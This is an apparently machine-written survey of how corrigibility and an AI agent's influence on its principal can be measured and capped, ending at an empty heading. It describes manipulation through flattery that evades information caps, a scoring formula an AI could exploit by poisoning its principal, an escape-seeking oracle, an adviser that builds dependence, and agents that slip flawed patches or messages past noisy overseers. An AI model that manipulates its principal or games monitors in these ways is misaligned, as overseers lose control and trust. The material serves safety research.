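Another commenter doubted that such a short-sighted AI could make long plans, and thought it might alter itself so that it would still serve today's principal tomorrow. Harms expected a corrigible AI to report such a flaw to the principal instead of exploiting it, and thought the formula would usually discourage the change too. The one exception was a case in which only people who cared about nothing but paperclips would ever order them. The AI might then take an order for paperclips as a reason to lock in that goal.

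### Values and plans

Even with the momentary baseline, the philosophy lesson lowers the AI's score if the lesson changes the principal's values as it happens. In the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms's other reply, to this objection, limits the problem by separating terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, from the plans they make to get them. Harms said the AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but should not tell them harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much they care about pigs.

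Harms gave the example of a drive home when an accident had closed the road through a small town, so Harms took a detour through the country. Learning of the accident changed the plan but not how Harms ranked the possible outcomes. Byrnes conceded that the original objection might have been overstated, but thought the distinction too abstract to build into the brain-like AI systems that Byrnes studies.

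This distinction explains why the fault report carries no penalty. However, the formula would permit even the stories about pigs if they offset something else that was pushing Harms's values away from the baseline.

Comparing values instead of instructions makes measurement harder, because an auditor can read an instruction but can only infer the values behind it. If the principal says "continue" after a persuasive message, they may have come to care less about sound work, or they may believe that the fault is minor. Only the first possibility, a change in values, affects the similarity factor.

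One commenter was disappointed by this reliance on the principal's values, because corrigibility had seemed to avoid the need to understand human values. Harms agreed that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of them to avoid disturbing them, but said designers would not have to supply it in advance.

### Influence that comes with the instruction

A commenter on Harms's proposal suggested letting the instruction determine how much influence is appropriate. A principal who says "teach me about philosophy" expects to change their mind about something. The AI should neither work to prevent this nor push them towards particular conclusions through carefully chosen explanations and framing. It should influence them about as much as a person ordinarily would when carrying out that instruction.

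To find that amount, the AI could consider the simple ways of carrying out the instruction and compare their effects on the principal's values. Suppose that ordinary philosophy courses shift values by between 0.05 and 0.15, with most near 0.1. A course that shifted them by 0.3 would be suspect, and so would a bland one that shifted them by only 0.01. Harms's original score would be higher for the bland course than for a typical one, 0.99 compared with 0.9, if both gave the principal equal power. Under the new proposal, the AI would prefer influence near the middle of the range, so it would avoid too little influence as well as too much, whereas an ordinary cap only limits too much. The commenter also wanted exceptions for actions that straightforwardly protect the principal's safety and communications, and thought the AI should ask when it was unsure how much influence the principal wanted.

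Harms found the idea promising but replied with a counterexample in which a Propagandist gives resources to any agent that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. An AI with an influence budget for teaching philosophy might use that budget to brainwash its principal in exchange for the resources.

For instance, it could teach a dull course that shifts the principal's values by 0.02 and shift them another 0.08 towards the Propagandist's cause. The total is 0.1, the same as for an honest course. If the Propagandist's payment lets the AI give the principal 1.5 times as much power, the deal scores 1.35 on Harms's formula, against 0.9 for an honest course. A cap on the amount of influence would not block the deal, and the higher corrigibility score would give the AI a reason to accept it.

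The commenter replied that both the kind and the amount of influence should be typical of the task. One way to apply this is to compare the principal's values with those they would have after an ordinary course, instead of after silence. Suppose an ordinary course leaves the principal's outlook unchanged with probability 0.9 and makes them more sceptical with probability 0.1. Under the deal, the probabilities are 0.9 for no change, 0.02 for scepticism and 0.08 for the Propagandist's cause. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.08.

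That comparison detects the change of direction, but two honest courses could easily differ by the same 0.08, for example if one made the principal more sceptical with probability 0.06 and the other with probability 0.14. It is easier to judge how the AI produced its effect. Ordinary philosophy teachers do not take payment from third parties to change their students' values, and an auditor could find such a deal in the AI's records without estimating anyone's values.

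The commenter imagined an insurance company that pays someone to stop smoking. The commenter thought that an AI receiving such an offer to change its principal's values should perhaps pass it on instead of rejecting it, because the principal might consider the new values an improvement and the payment free money. The commenter added that an AI still free to weigh the benefits of changing its principal's values probably has too much latitude. Once the AI has explained the important benefits and harms and the principal has agreed, it should give very little weight to any that it thought too trivial to mention.

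Harms thinks this kind of consent has to come from what the principal says, not from the AI's guesses about what they want. Harms imagines wanting on Monday to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to bring this about by rearranging Harms's neurons. A corrigible AI should leave the neurons alone even if the mistrust is unjustified. It could follow an explicit command to bring about certain values, but it should not pursue them on its own initiative.

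Potham and Harms (2025) propose a more uncomfortable training example in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*. A principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and tries to teach them accurate history instead. Potham and Harms label this not corrigible, because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. In terms of an influence budget, a principal who requests a pamphlet has not given the AI permission to change their views, however mistaken they are. Potham and Harms would deal with harmful requests partly through technical limits that apply whatever the principal commands.

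Instructions for new kinds of work are harder to handle because there may be no ordinary way to carry them out. An AI that has discovered something no human understands has no range of typical explanations to compare with its own. Typical behavior may also be bad. If most sales assistants exaggerate, an AI instructed to recommend a product could exaggerate too and stay near the middle of the range of typical recommendations.

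Attaching an allowance to each instruction also gives the agent a reason to seek more instructions. If every request for a philosophy lesson carries an allowance of 0.1, an AI that ends each lesson on a cliffhanger can obtain another 0.1 whenever the principal asks for the next. The principal's values could change a lot over a year, even if no single lesson is unusual. A ledger like the one described for impact penalties would limit the total influence, though it would eventually stop the lessons even if the principal really wanted to continue.

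### The error in the power term

Harms warned from the start that the formula was surely wrong and that developers should not build training around it. Harms thought it safer to have an AI imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. Potham and Harms nevertheless listed reinforcement learning on a formal corrigibility measure as one of five possible training methods. The AI would practise with simulated principals, and developers would use its successful attempts to train language models.

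Later in 2025, Harms reported that the power term had a critical flaw, because an AI that maximised it would try to ruin the world. The power term is the difference between two terms, and the AI can increase it by improving the outcomes in the first, as Harms intended, or by worsening those in the second. In the second term, the person always acts on their real values, whereas in the first, their action comes from a different set of values and so usually conflicts with their real ones. An AI that can tell what people really want can therefore obey when actions and values conflict and do as much damage as possible when they match.

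A simpler version of Alice's dinner, with two equally likely sets of values, shows the effect. One set assigns 100 to pizza and 0 to cake, the other does the reverse, and both assign −100 to poison. A servant who always brings what Alice orders scores 100 in the first term. In the second, the order comes from v′, which agrees with v half the time, so the average is 50 and power is 100 − 50 = 50.

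A malicious servant reads Alice's face and brings poison when her order matches her real taste, but obeys when it doesn't. In the first term, the order and the taste match half the time, so the values 100 and −100 average to 0. In the second term, they always match, so the average is −100. Power is 0 − (−100) = 100, twice the obedient servant's. Real people usually order what they want, so the real Alice would nearly always get poison.

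When proposing the formula, Harms noticed that an AI could gain by making the second term worse, but was unsure how much to worry. Harms reasoned that the AI could not make that term much worse without also spoiling the first. None of the other researchers who read the work seemed to have noticed the flaw, and Harms found it only while working through a toy problem that a commenter had asked about.

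The simplest repair is to delete the second term. The obedient servant then scores 100 and the malicious one 0. But Harms saw a new danger. An AI given an ambiguous instruction would serve whatever most simple value functions have in common, and if gaining power would help satisfy most of them, it might gather power until the principal made their wishes clear. Another repair keeps the second term but draws a third set of values to represent the person's real taste in that term, so the order no longer always matches their taste. In the dinner example, the obedient servant then scores 50 and the malicious one 25. Harms thought this version too complicated, disliked that it kept the minus sign, and preferred to abandon the formula except as a cautionary tale. Harms still considers corrigibility the most promising single goal for an AI.

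Neither repair changes the similarity factor, which compares the principal's actual values under two policies and does not appear in the power formula. Even with a corrected power term, the AI would still lower its score by teaching philosophy or protecting its principal from a cult, and a large enough gain in empowerment would still outweigh a large change in values. A perfect similarity factor would not have prevented the disaster either, because the malicious servant can poison Alice without changing what she wants. Similarity can therefore stay at 1 while the malicious servant earns twice the obedient servant's score.

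## Mutual information and channel capacity between agent and principal

Harms's score compares the principal's values under two policies, and nobody can observe those values directly. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, offers a measure that needs only the probabilities of messages and instructions. The mutual information between a message X and an instruction Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

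Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning the agent's message reduces uncertainty about the principal's instruction, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the fault example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent reports the fault or stays silent. The principal then says "stop" with an overall probability of 0.65, so the uncertainty about the instruction is 0.93 bits. Knowing the message reduces this to an average of 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.21 bits.

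That figure depends on how often the agent sends each message. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the largest value that any mix of messages could achieve:

C = max over P(x) of I(X; Y).

If the agent can only stay silent or report the fault, the capacity is 0.22 bits. If it can also send the flattering message, the capacity rises to 0.76 bits, even if it never sends that message. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as factual influence and capacity as potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate. Someone worried about manipulation might prefer capacity, since a rare message could do the most harm.

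### How much the principal can change the agent

Alex Turner used capacity to measure influence in the opposite direction, from a human to an AI. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), the two act in a shared environment, and a fixed rule determines how their actions change each other's policies. If π_H is the human's policy now and π_AI is the AI's policy at a chosen later time, the AI's score is

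max over P(π_H) of I(π_H; π_AI),

given the present state and the AI's present policy. The maximum ranges over the policies that the human is able to think of. If the human can reliably install any one of eight policies in the AI, the score is 3 bits. If the AI kills or disables the human before any change, the score is 0. An AI that merely copies the human's movements does not score well either, because only changes to its policy count.

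In Turner's toy example, a human and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue. The human can reprogram the AI through a terminal unless the AI has disabled it. The AI can force a colour, which overrides the human's choice and blocks reprogramming on that turn. It can also try to manipulate the human, which has the same effect but only some of the time. An AI that disables the terminal immediately or always forces a colour gets the lowest possible score.

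The more often manipulation succeeds, the lower the score. Suppose the human can only keep the AI's current policy or replace it with one alternative. The score is 1 bit if replacement always works, and 0.32 bits if manipulation defeats half the attempts. Turner argues that persuasion does not lower the score in this way, because the human could still decide to ignore what the AI says.

Counting everything the human could do also gives high scores to some terrible AIs. Turner's own example is an AI that kills the human just before adopting the policy the human asked for. An AI that always does the opposite of its instructions can score well too. A commenter described an AI that locks the human in a box with a computer that fully controls the AI's policy but requires a password. This AI scores high because the human could enter the password. The same commenter pointed out that an AI could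 also score well by offering to obey anyone who first enters its torture chamber, because the maximum includes policies that no human would follow.

Another commenter objected that the score ignores whether the available policies are good. If there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones, an AI that offers a free choice among the good ones scores about 100 bits, while one that offers only the bad ones scores about 166. Turner proposed the score as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as a solution, and warned that having a smart AI optimise it would not be safe.

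*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such failures are general. It compares the capacity of a human's actions to affect the future with the human's chances of attaining each of several possible goals. If someone rewires a control panel so that every button produces the result of a different button, the mutual information between the human's goal and the outcome stays the same, but the human never attains the goal. A robot that maximises capacity can also choose an interface with wide influence over irrelevant details over one through which the human could attain any goal. Even in simulated environments that ruled out both problems, the two measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

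### Counting the futures that remain

A forum post, *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read*, argues against defining corrigibility by yes-or-no conditions such as "the user can shut the AI down". An AI that released a swarm of world-consuming nanobots and then shut down when asked would meet this condition, even though the user would have lost control of the future. The post treats corrigibility as a matter of degree because a useful agent has to affect the future, which usually rules out some possibilities.

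Let F(a) be the number of futures that a person, a, could reach if an agent, b, did not exist, and F_b(a) the number they can reach when it does. A simple way to write the post's corrigibility coefficient is

C_b = F_b(a) / F(a).

The coefficient is 1 if the agent takes away none of the person's options and lowest if it leaves the person only one possible future. In a world without chance, the logarithm of the number of reachable futures is also the channel capacity from the person's actions to the future, so the coefficient is closely related to Turner's score.

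The agent's objective combines the coefficient with its task utility, using a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the post's example, the agent and the person share a battery, and every move uses one unit of charge. The agent moves first and then shuts down. At λ = 0, it maximizes only its task utility and uses all the charge, so the person can't move. At λ = 1, it leaves the person as many moves as possible. At a suitable intermediate weight, it makes a move that increases its utility by 2 and reduces the number of states the person can reach by one.

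This penalizes lost options but does not cap how many can be lost. According to the post, rescaling the task utility has the same effect as changing λ, so λ = 0.5 means nothing until someone fixes the utility's scale. The post suggests starting with λ near 1 and lowering it gradually. A commenter replied that an agent at λ = 1 might stop people from reducing their own options, for example by gluing a vase to a shelf to keep it from falling.

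The coefficient also measures influence on instructions poorly because, like Nayebi's auxiliary utility for the off-switch, it misses persuasion. After the flattering message, the principal could still say "stop", so no future has become unreachable. The post's author expects that an agent with this objective would often try to influence the person's utility function.

### Limiting what the agent can send

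To limit steering, a principal needs to measure how much the agent's messages influence the next instruction. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a simple cap on that channel. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. The paper makes worst-case assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would cause people to release it.

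A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list that its designers believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. A counterfactual oracle has no length limit. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. The short list, by contrast, works even if the oracle has an incentive to manipulate people.

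If the list has m answers, the mutual information between the answer and the next instruction cannot exceed log₂ m bits. Designers can establish this limit by counting the answers, whereas limits based on total variation or on changes in values require both a baseline and a model of the principal. The limit also covers everything the agent could send, so it does not depend on how the agent behaved during testing.

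Even a very short list of possible answers can include self-fulfilling ones. If investors buy whatever share the oracle predicts will rise, the prediction may come true only because the oracle made it. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The question "What will the principal's next instruction be?" does not meet this condition if the principal tends to do what the agent predicts.

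### What an intervention repairs

Capacity describes what an agent could do. To estimate what it actually does, an auditor might calculate mutual information from past messages and instructions, but this can mistake a shared cause for influence, as with a warning light that both the agent and the principal can see. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem to tracing the course of a river. Hydrologists add a dye that does not normally occur in the water and look for it downstream. Similarly, an auditor can set the message independently of everything else and observe the instruction. Ay and Polani's information flow is the mutual information that results:

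I(X → Y) = Σ P(x) P(y | do(x)) log₂ [P(y | do(x)) / Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | do(x′))].

In one of their examples, two systems produce identical records. Suppose that in the first system, the agent recommends each week what the principal ordered the week before, and the principal orders what the agent recommended the week before. If they start with opposite choices, both alternate between "continue" and "stop". In the second system, they also start with opposite choices, but each reverses its own previous choice and ignores the other. Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence between two series of events, is 0 in both systems. If an auditor sets the agent's recommendation by a coin toss, the principal's next order matches it in the first system and is unaffected in the second, so the information flow is 1 bit in the first and 0 bits in the second.

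An auditor still has to decide which other circumstances to hold fixed. If none are fixed, information flow does not detect the influence of the message whose opposite effects on busy and quiet days cancel. But fixing circumstances can also hide influence. Suppose the agent sends "fault" exactly when the warning light is on, and the principal follows the message. Fixing the light also fixes the message, so the measured flow is zero even though the principal relies on the message completely.

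Janzing and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the divergence that results from cutting a link. They cut the link by replacing each message with one drawn at random from the agent's usual mix. In their vaccine example, they compare the outcome of giving doses to people who ask for them with the outcome of giving the same number of doses to people at random. If the light is on half the time, the measure gives 1 bit for the message that copies it. It also gives 1 bit for a message whose effect completely reverses between busy and quiet days, if both messages and both kinds of day are equally common.

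### A message that never varies

Intervening does not help if the agent always sends the same message. Suppose the agent chooses at random between silence and the flattering message. The principal says "continue" with probability 0.6 after silence and with probability 1 after the flattering message. The last column gives the average total variation distance from the distribution of replies that would have followed silence.

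| How often the agent flatters | Mutual information | Average distance from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.007 bits | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.24 bits | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.028 bits | 0.396 |
| Always | 0 bits | 0.40 |

An agent that always flatters its principal has the greatest effect on its instructions, but the mutual information between its messages and those instructions is zero. The message is always the same, so knowing it does not help predict the instruction. An agent that wanted to manipulate its principal could therefore comply with a cap on mutual information by sending the same manipulative message every time.

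Information flow is also zero in this case, because the formula weights each message by how often the agent sends it. Cutting the link changes nothing either, because it replaces the message with a random draw from the agent's usual messages, which are all the same. An auditor could withhold some messages, but the table shows that the score would then depend on how many. Withholding 1% of the flattering messages gives 0.028 bits and withholding half gives 0.24 bits, although the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

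*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) criticises both information flow and Janzing and colleagues' measure because neither answers a clear causal question, and proposes measuring the effect of particular values instead. For the flattering message, an auditor could measure how far the instructions that follow it diverge from those that follow silence. This Kullback–Leibler divergence is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits, however often the agent flatters. The approach solves the problem but again requires a baseline, with all the difficulties of choosing one.

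Capacity is also nonzero here. It is 0.25 bits when the available messages are silence and flattery, even for an agent that always stays silent. Capacity can therefore limit what an agent is able to do, but it does not distinguish an agent that manipulates its principal from one that doesn't.

### Bits and stakes

An agent that chooses among eight messages can send at most 3 bits per message. A choice between "continue" and "stop" contains at most 1 bit, so two messages are enough to determine it. Reducing the options from eight to two would lower the cap from 3 bits to 1 without necessarily reducing the agent's influence on that choice. The number of bits is also the same whether the instruction concerns the colour of a wall or the launch of a dangerous product.

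The score can also depend on how many people receive the message. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, one variable with two equally likely values is copied by n others, and its total causal influence is n bits. If ten departments each follow the same yes-or-no recommendation, it carries 1 bit but has 10 bits of influence, which an auditor who measures only message length would miss.

Economists have studied how much a limited channel weakens a persuader. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) gives an example in which a firm wants investors to approve as many projects as possible. Half the projects are good. Approving a good one earns the investors 1 and approving a bad one costs them 7, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure that it is good. The firm does best by recommending every good project and one in seven of the bad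 ones. Investors know this rule, but they still approve 4/7 of the projects (about 57%), and on average they gain nothing.

If the firm may send only half as many yes-or-no messages as it has projects, it could discuss half the projects and say nothing about the rest, which would win approval for 2/7 (28.6%) of all projects. Pairing the projects and sending one message about each pair raises this to 1/3 (33.3%). When there are many projects, choosing the messages based on all the projects jointly can bring approvals close to 51.9%, so halving the number of messages can reduce approvals by less than a tenth.

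The same example shows that a cap on bits can restrict honesty more than manipulation. Telling investors exactly which projects are good takes 1 bit per project. Without a cap, the firm's best strategy conveys 0.69 bits per project, because it mixes some bad projects with the good ones. A cap of 0.7 bits per project would leave that strategy available to a firm with many projects but make full disclosure impossible.

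Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, prove a related result for persuaders who have k messages. Adding one message can increase the persuader's gain by at most 2/(k − 1) of its current value. With 101 messages, that is 2%, so removing one message from a long list makes little difference. Both papers assume listeners who know the persuader's strategy and draw correct conclusions from each message, so a principal who takes flattery at face value would be easier to steer.

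### Adding up bits over repeated exchanges

Bits are convenient for a long-running budget because the chain rule divides the total exactly among the messages:

I(X₁, …, X_T; Y) = Σ_t I(X_t; Y | X₁, …, X_{t−1}).

Each term must be conditioned on the earlier messages because it measures what a message adds to them. Suppose the agent sends two messages, each independently and equally likely to be "red" or "blue", and the principal says "stop" exactly when they match. Neither message alone has mutual information with the instruction, but together they determine it, so the total is 1 bit.

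Tests that remove one message at a time can fail in the opposite way, by missing influence. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender that transmits the same bit several times to a receiver that follows the majority. If an agent repeats its advice in three messages to such a receiver, removing any one doesn't change the receiver's decision, yet the three together carry 1 bit of influence. An auditor would have to remove two or more messages at once to detect that influence.

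When the principal gives a new instruction after each message, the corresponding total is directed information. It adds up, at each step, how much the messages so far reveal about the latest instruction beyond what earlier instructions reveal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a sum for a human's actions and show that it cannot exceed T log₂ |A|, where T is the number of steps and |A| is the number of available actions. For an agent that sends T messages from a list of m, the limit is T log₂ m, so twenty messages from a list of eight could carry at most 60 bits. Like transfer entropy, directed information would not detect the influence in the example where the agent and principal copy each other every week.

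A limit on the length of each message can fail over a series of messages, just as a cap on the impact of each step can fail over a series of steps. Armstrong and O'Rorke consider designers who are confident that any 5-bit message is harmless but need 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. If they ask two oracles for 5 bits each, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. Splitting the question this way is safe only if the designers can check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. For the same reason, a low-bandwidth oracle's objective must include only the reward for its next answer.

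Adding up bits also assumes that a designer knows how strongly the principal reacts, and the agent can change that. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser whose user follows its advice in a share ε of cases and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. A message can increase this share:

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If a principal who would otherwise always say "continue" follows yes-or-no advice 10% of the time, the capacity of the channel is 0.05 bits. At 90% it is 0.76 bits. A measurement made when the agent was first deployed would soon be far too low, although the 1-bit limit from the length of the list would still hold.

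Oberman's adviser earns approval, and users who rely on it approve of it more. In one numerical example, each round spent building reliance lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. If reliance never fades and the adviser discounts future approval by 5% per round, its best plan is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows it about 47% of the time, and then only give good answers. A check on individual messages cannot reliably detect this, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway.

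Resetting the relationship can remove the incentive. In the same example, the adviser never has a reason to build reliance if it returns to zero after every 15 rounds, but does if the resets are 16 rounds apart. This threshold depends on the numbers Oberman chose and on the assumption that a reset erases the user's reliance. If the user still trusts the adviser after its memory is erased, its influence can remain high. An external cap on ε would limit how much control the user could lose in future, even if the adviser tried to do harm, but it would not reverse past steering. Oberman also points out that the people who enforce such a cap may themselves use AI advice.

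## Calibrated thresholds: setting a cap when the influence score contains errors

A cap on influence applies to a measured score, which contains errors. A designer who wants an agent's true influence to stay below 1.0 must therefore decide how high a measured score to allow. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* helps by providing a rule for making an agent more cautious after it does harm and a limit on how far errors in several scores can distort their total. The paper scores actions in general, such as changes to software or moves in a game, so applying its results to influence on a principal's instructions is an extension.

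### A penalty from several overseers

In this method, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility, U. One of them, a₀, is a default that the designers consider safe. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models or simple automatic checks, then scores every action. If q_i(a) is overseer i's score for action a, the penalty is

Δ(a) = Σ_i |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|,

and the agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a). The penalty has the same form as in attainable utility preservation, but the scores can come from anything that produces a number.

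To measure influence this way, each overseer could estimate the probability that the principal will say "continue" after a given message. Suppose three overseers all estimate 0.6 after the default message, and 0.9, 0.95 and 0.85 after a second message. The penalty for the second message is 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.9.

### Adjusting the weight after each action

The weight λ sets a price and not a cap. The designer chooses a target, α, for the average loss, where the loss ℓ is a number from 0 to 1 that records how harmful an action turned out to be. After each action, the weight changes to

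λ_next = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below 1 in 20.

Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ̄ a weight high enough to make the agent choose the default in every situation. After T actions, the average loss is at most

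α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T.

The proof adds up the adjustments to λ. The average loss can exceed α only if λ has risen overall. But λ cannot rise much above λ̄, because above λ̄ the agent takes the default, which causes no loss and lowers λ again. If λ̄ is 3 and λ starts at 0, the second term adds 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 1 point after 1,100.

This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it allows harm early on. In the same example, the agent could cause harm with each of its first eleven actions before λ passed 3, and eleven harmful messages could be enough to steer a whole project. The paper proves that such cases make it impossible to improve much on the second term, and it warns that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

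The guarantee also assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the default action never causes loss, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that someone observes the loss after each action. The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy for influence. If no overseer's score distinguishes a manipulative message from the default, the penalty is zero and no weight on the penalty will stop the agent from sending the message. To observe the loss, someone has to find out whether each message steered the principal, which depends on what the principal would have said otherwise. An auditor could instead record whether the principal reverses an instruction after seeing all the evidence, but the guarantee would then cover only reversals.

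Late or inaccurate reports of the loss weaken the guarantee. A delay of up to D actions adds at most D/T. With 95% confidence, random errors that average out to zero and have a spread of 0.1 add at most 1.4 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.24 points after 10,000. Consistent errors of up to 0.1 can add up to 10 points permanently.

### Tests on software and games

The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, and the experimenters allowed it more steps for some than for others. In about half the cases, they secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch was the default. Ten overseers based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each patch after reading it alongside four random files from the project.

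The last column of the table adds a comparison that is not in the paper: how many issues the agent would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the default and its own favourite patch, with the odds set to produce the same share of flawed patches.

| Target for flawed patches | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
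| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The results stayed close to or below the targets. However, the overseers' scores raised the share of solved issues by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points over random choice, or fewer than four issues out of 300. The update rule can meet a target even if the scores barely distinguish good patches from bad ones, because it keeps raising the weight until the agent falls back on the default often enough. A replication with GPT-5.4 models is consistent with this. With a target of 5%, the agent's rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten.

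The rule's main strength is that it adapts. When the experimenters raised the chance of a planted flaw from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of flawed patches stayed at 6.1% against a target of 5%. It rose to 18.2% under a rival method, in which overseers voted on each patch with an adjustable pass mark.

A second experiment, more relevant to influence, used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which has labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception and manipulation. In one game, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without a penalty. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rate was 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without a penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the game and judged the violations, so any manipulation it failed to recognise counted as harmless.

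### A safety margin for bounded errors

The paper's second result applies directly to a cap. Suppose each overseer's score is an ideal score plus an error, and overseer i's error is never larger than σ_i in either direction. Let σ be the sum of these limits. The penalty uses the difference between two scores, one for the action and one for the default, and each may be wrong by σ_i. The difference may therefore be wrong by 2σ_i. Taking absolute values cannot enlarge an error, since ||x + e| − |x|| ≤ |e| for any numbers x and e. Adding up over the overseers gives

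|measured Δ − ideal Δ| ≤ 2σ.

With three scores that may each be wrong by 0.05, σ is 0.15 and the margin is 0.3. To keep the ideal penalty at or below 1.0, the designer must reject any reading above 0.7. This threshold also rejects some acceptable messages. A message with an ideal penalty of 0.4 or less is certain to pass, but one at 0.5 could read as 0.8 and be rejected.

The paper uses the bound to estimate how large the weight λ must be, not to set a cap. If every harmful action has an ideal penalty of at least 1.0 and no action beats the default by more than 1 in utility, a weight of 1 is enough when the scores are exact. With a margin of 0.3, the required weight rises to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the margin is as large as the smallest ideal penalty for a harmful action, the bound no longer guarantees that any weight will work.

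A margin can also block the messages a principal most needs. In the fault example, the true report changes the chance of "stop" by 0.5. With one score that may be wrong by 0.05, capping true influence at 0.5 requires a measured cap of 0.4, and an accurate reading of the report would exceed that. A measured cap of 0.6 would be needed to guarantee that the report gets through, but it would allow true influence to reach 0.7.

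### When the agent picks the message

The 2σ bound holds for every message at once, so it doesn't matter how the agent chooses among them. But it requires a limit on the worst possible error, and tests of a learned score usually measure only its typical error, which is not enough when something selects messages by their scores.

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 messages, each with a true influence of 1.0. The score is right on average, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the cap on measured influence is 0.7, each draft has about a 1 in 740 chance of passing, but there is a 74% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will pass. The lowest score is on average about 0.68, which is 3.2 standard deviations too low. An agent that sends whichever draft passes will send the one whose influence the score most underestimates, even if it knows nothing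 about how the score works.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for this average gap in standard deviations:

(0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴,

where n is the number of drafts. It gives 0.85 for three drafts, 2.5 for a hundred, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. Decision analysts know the effect as the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, who studied what happens when people rank options by imperfect estimates and take the estimates at face value.

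If the errors are independent and normal, a larger margin can allow for selection. To keep the chance that the score underestimates any of 1,000 drafts by more than the margin below 1%, the margin must be about 4.3 standard deviations, which lowers the measured cap to 0.57. For a million drafts it must be 5.6, which lowers the cap to 0.44. Another option is to measure the chosen message again, because the new reading has its own random error, unrelated to the one that helped the message get chosen. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. It pulls each estimate towards what is typical of the group, so an unusually low reading counts for less. To use it for influence, an auditor would need to know how influential the agent's drafts typically are, which the agent can change.

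*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a true cap that allows for the bias introduced by selecting a limit from risk estimates. It starts with a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and limits how much more often a new policy may take any action than the safe policy does. If the limit is 5 and the safe policy sends a certain flattering message 1% of the time, the new policy may send it up to about 5% of the time. The method raises the limit step by step from the safest value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the target, counting the next, unseen case as the worst possible. It searches this way because choosing the loosest limit that looks safe would favour estimates that understate the risk. In a test on artificial sequences modelled on biological molecules, the uncontrolled policy broke the constraints in more than 80% of its samples,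 while the method kept this rate under control.

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, with a small allowance for how much the limit depends on any single data point. A limit that meets it could therefore still permit manipulation aimed at a few principals. The guarantee also assumes that the agent keeps meeting the same kinds of situations, which would no longer be true if a principal came to rely on the agent's advice.

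### Rare, extreme errors

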